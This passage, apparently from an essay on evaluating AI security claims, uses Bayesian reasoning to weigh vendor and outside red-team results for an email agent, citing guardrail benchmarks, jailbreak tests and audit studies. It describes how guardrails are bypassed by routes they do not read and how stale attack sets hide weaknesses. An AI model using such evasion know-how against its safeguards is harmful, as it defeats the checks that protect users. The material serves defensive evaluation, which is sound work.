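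The link between industry funding and favourable results varies widely in strength. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of trials with only industry funding and 80.1% of those with mixed funding. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites a finding that nutrition studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as those with no industry funding. But *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of additives to infant formula, found no significant link. Only 11 of those trials were clearly free of industry money, so the review could easily have missed a real effect.

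The buyer shouldn't apply any of these rates to AI security. Drug companies may sponsor trials of the drugs most likely to work, so a favourable result isn't necessarily false. The arithmetic doesn't transfer either, because *w* depends on how many independent studies are favourable. Suppose the whole of Cochrane's 1.27 came from passes that would have happened anyway. Then *w* would be 0.27 if half of independent studies were favourable, but 0.63 if 70% were. The direction of the effect does carry over, and so does the warning that a checklist may not detect it.

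Hiring an outsider doesn't necessarily make a result more trustworthy. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where plants usually chose and paid their own pollution auditors. When a separate agency took new readings at plants that kept this system, it found that 29% of audits had falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Auditors often charged less than the readings would have cost to take, so some probably never took them.

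The researchers changed the audit system for half of the plants, assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee from a central pool. They also had a fifth of the readings checked without warning and, in the second year, tied auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance became 80% less likely, and the plants then polluted less. Auditors who worked under the old and new systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one.

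This is strong evidence that the terms of an audit can matter more than who conducts it, and it supports proposals for a common fund to pay AI assessors. But the researchers tested the changes as a package, so nobody can tell how much central payment would have achieved without the surprise checks. They also warn that the findings may not apply to other sectors. A second agency can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney a week later, but a failed attack on an AI system doesn't show whether a better attacker would have succeeded.

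### Gaps between vendors' and outsiders' results

The most relevant evidence would compare vendors' and outsiders' figures for the same AI systems, but there is little of it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. The study doesn't report whether developers' scores were usually higher, so it can't show that developers exaggerate. Also, most of the benchmarks measure ability rather than security.

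Scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ even when no vendor is involved. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes researchers who reran 14 public benchmarks on three models and compared the answers one by one with the official records. They found truncated replies, random variation, and one benchmark on which the two runs had used different questions because the rows of a data file had changed order. A buyer who finds different scores in two reports should look for causes like these before suspecting the vendor.

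Comparisons of guardrails, the filters that companies sell to protect AI systems, show how much a vendor's choices can affect the results. In *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) rank their own company's product first and report that it caught 96.5% of harmful inputs. A rival, GuardionAI, ranks its own product first in an undated leaderboard, *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages*. Amazon's guardrail caught 87.2% of harmful inputs in one comparison and 5.7% in the other.

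Both figures could be honest results of different tests. Li and colleagues counted a catch when any of Amazon's filters responded, including those for hate and violence, and many of their test inputs asked for content of that kind. GuardionAI switched on only the filters for injections and jailbreaks, and some of its attacks built up over several messages. GuardionAI also chose to rank products by a score that combines catches and false alarms. Ranking the four products with results by false alarms alone would put Amazon's first and GuardionAI's last, because Amazon's wrongly flagged only 0.3% of harmless inputs and GuardionAI's wrongly flagged 16.3%.

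A single unreported choice can have an even larger effect. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured what share of a protected system's refusals came from the guardrail rather than the model behind it. The guardrail's share was zero when the attack arrived by a route the guardrail didn't read, and 41% to 45% when the guardrail read what the attacker had sent. The share rose to 99% when the tester gave the guardrail the plain request behind the attack, but the guardrail couldn't reach that figure in real use. Under current reporting conventions, all three tests would have the same description.

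### Hard cases

A failure reported by a vendor deserves more belief than a pass from the same vendor. In the model, an unsafe system produces a reported failure with probability (1 − *w*)(1 − *b*), and an acceptable system does so with probability (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*). The *w* cancels out of the ratio between them, which is 0.95/0.05, or 19, with the inputs above. If the buyer starts from even odds, a reported failure raises the chance that the system is unsafe to 95%, however little the buyer trusts the vendor's passes. The buyer still has to check that the scoring didn't count harmless replies as successful attacks. A vendor can also admit to a small problem and keep quiet about a large one, or publicise a fault in last year's model to sell this year's.

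Two outside tests that share a benchmark provide little more evidence than one. If *w* is 0.1 for each test and the tests have nothing in common, passing both cuts the chance that the system is unsafe to about 2%. If both use the same stale attacks, the system will pass both because the attacks are stale, and the second pass only lowers the chance from 13% to 10%. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) shows how this could happen. Attacks from existing benchmarks never succeeded against any set-up, even one with no defence, because the underlying model was recent. Two laboratories using those attacks would both have reported a success rate of zero. Newly written attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and between 2.5% and 20% of the time with a defence.

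A strong test of an old version becomes less valuable the more likely it is that something important has changed. Suppose a test with *w* at 0.1 left a 13% chance that the old version was unsafe. If there is a one in ten chance that an update made the result irrelevant and put the buyer back at even odds, the chance that the new version is unsafe is 17%. If the chance of such an update is one in two, the risk rises to 32%, hardly better than after a current vendor test with *w* at 0.5. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state the conditions they depend on and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Few reports do this yet, so the buyer has to ask for a list of changes.

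Full documentation can make an unvalidated result more credible than a vaguely validated one. If a vendor publishes its attacks, settings and logs, anyone can rerun a sample, and a vendor that expects this has a reason to be careful. Such documentation is rare. For 180 pairings with results from both developers and outsiders, Reuel and colleagues found that developers on average supplied none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while outsiders supplied 16.6%. Even complete records of a well-run test don't show how many other tests the vendor ran, so they do little to rule out selective publication unless the vendor also published its plan beforehand.

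A vendor's silence is harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how often other vendors publish results. If 90% of vendors with acceptable products and 60% of vendors with unsafe products published results, silence would quadruple the odds that a product is unsafe. If the shares were 10% and 5%, silence would hardly change the odds. The lack of an outside test is often closer to the second case. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download, found that only eight included any third-party evaluation.

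A refusal to answer a direct question is more revealing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company denies access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. The email vendor refused to release the third security firm's January findings. Suppose the vendor would have released good findings three times in four and bad ones one time in four. The refusal then triples the odds that the agent is unsafe. If *w* for the original "0 of 520" was 0.7, the claim had lowered the buyer's estimate of the probability that the agent is unsafe from 50% to 42%. The refusal raises it to 69%, so the buyer should have been more worried than before reading the sales material.

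### Why the label isn't enough

An outside test can be weak too, so it doesn't always deserve a lower value of *w* than a vendor test. MLCommons, an industry consortium, tested many systems with and without jailbreaks for its *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026). On average, the jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. But three systems, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests, most likely because those jailbreaks were poor attacks on those systems. Such a result isn't good evidence that these systems can resist a capable attacker, even though an independent consortium ran the test.

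Work published under an outside laboratory's name can also have vendor support. According to IT Brief UK's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026), the testing company NSS Labs published a framework for independent validation of guardrails with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft. AWS and Microsoft both sell guardrails. The framework may be excellent, but a buyer who saw only the laboratory's name wouldn't know that companies selling guardrails had supported it.

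Government testers need checking too. A June 2026 executive order lets the director of the US National Security Agency both set the classified standard for models with advanced hacking abilities and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no qualified outsider to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money and so have no stake in the outcome.

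Discounting all vendor tests equally would also be unfair to vendors that test well, and would give them less reason to do so. A vendor that hires strong attackers, publishes its failures and opens its logs would get no more credit than one that reruns an outdated list of attacks. The label is a reasonable starting point for *w*, but the buyer should adjust *w* for what the testers did. The medical evidence is a reason to keep some discount for a vendor's own test even when its methods look faultless.

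### From belief to permission

How sure the buyer needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Kaur defines *L* as the harm from approving an unsafe system divided by the harm from a needless delay. Approval makes sense when the odds that the system is unsafe are no higher than 1 to *L*. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers a wrong approval 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts from even odds. A clean result then has to cut the odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 independent trials if the unsafe rate is 1%. But the likelihood ratio can't fall below *w*, so if *w* is even 0.02, no number of trials would be enough.

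*L* can differ between permissions for the same product. These are the buyer's rough estimates for the three months that another round of testing would take. The second and third rows compare each permission with approving every message.

| What the agent may do | Net cost if it is unsafe | Gain if it is acceptable | *L* | Highest acceptable chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write drafts, with the user approving every message | None, because it saves $150,000 and leaks cost $60,000 | $150,000 | None | Any |
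| Reply to known contacts without approval | $40,000 | $10,000 | 4 | 20% |
| Write to anyone without approval | $230,000 | $10,000 | 23 | 4% |

Drafting accounts for most of the time the agent saves, and the approval step limits the damage it can do, so the buyer would allow drafting even if it knew the agent was unsafe. Removing the approval step would save much less time and risk far more damage.

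The next table lists the permitted use for each type of evidence. Its limits fit these costs, and a hospital or a bank would set stricter ones. Government tests and open competitions belong in the row that matches what the testers did.

| Evidence | Tested set-up matches the live one | Tested set-up differs or is out of date |
|---|---|---|
| No result, or a figure without details | Drafts with approval, for a few pilot users | The same |
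| Documented vendor test, with or without a methodology review | Drafts with approval, for everyone | Drafts with approval, for a few pilot users |
| One outside test with its own adaptive attacks | Unapproved replies to known contacts | Drafts with approval, for everyone |
| Several such tests by separate teams with different attacks and a plan fixed beforehand | Unapproved messages to anyone, with monitoring | Unapproved replies to known contacts if the change is small, otherwise drafts with approval |
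| A failure that the tester can reproduce, whoever reports it | Drafts with approval for a few pilot users, with the failed route closed | The same, until a retest |

The top row allows only a pilot because a buyer without details doesn't know every way information can leave the product, so can't be sure the approval step covers them all.

The email agent is in the bottom row. The red-teamer would be about 48 times as likely to get four leaks from 60 mailboxes if they could break 10% of such mailboxes as if they could break 1%. If the buyer started at even odds, the chance that the agent is unsafe is now about 98%. The buyer therefore disconnects the calendar and gives the agent to its 25 volunteers, who approve every message. The $60,000 estimate for leaks is based on users wrongly approving one leaking draft in five. If the volunteers approve more than half of the planted drafts, leaks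 would cost more than the agent saves, and the company will stop using it.

The vendor's 1,000 clean attacks on the repaired version don't change this. With *w* at 0.5 and even starting odds, they leave a 35% chance that the agent is unsafe, well above the 20% limit for unapproved replies. From the same even odds, a pass by one outside red-teamer on 60 fresh mailboxes would lower the chance to 19%, just under the limit. If the buyer initially thought the repaired agent twice as likely to be unsafe as acceptable, the same pass would leave a 32% chance. The buyer decides to hire two red-teamers who work separately and have different backgrounds, since people with the same training may miss the same weakness. If the agent passes both tests, the chance falls to between 5% and 10%, depending on the starting odds, and the buyer will reconnect the calendar and allow unapproved replies to known contacts.

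Letting the agent message strangers without approval would require a third red-teamer to get below 4%, and would save only $10,000 a quarter. So the buyer decides to keep the approval step for new addresses, no matter how well the agent does.
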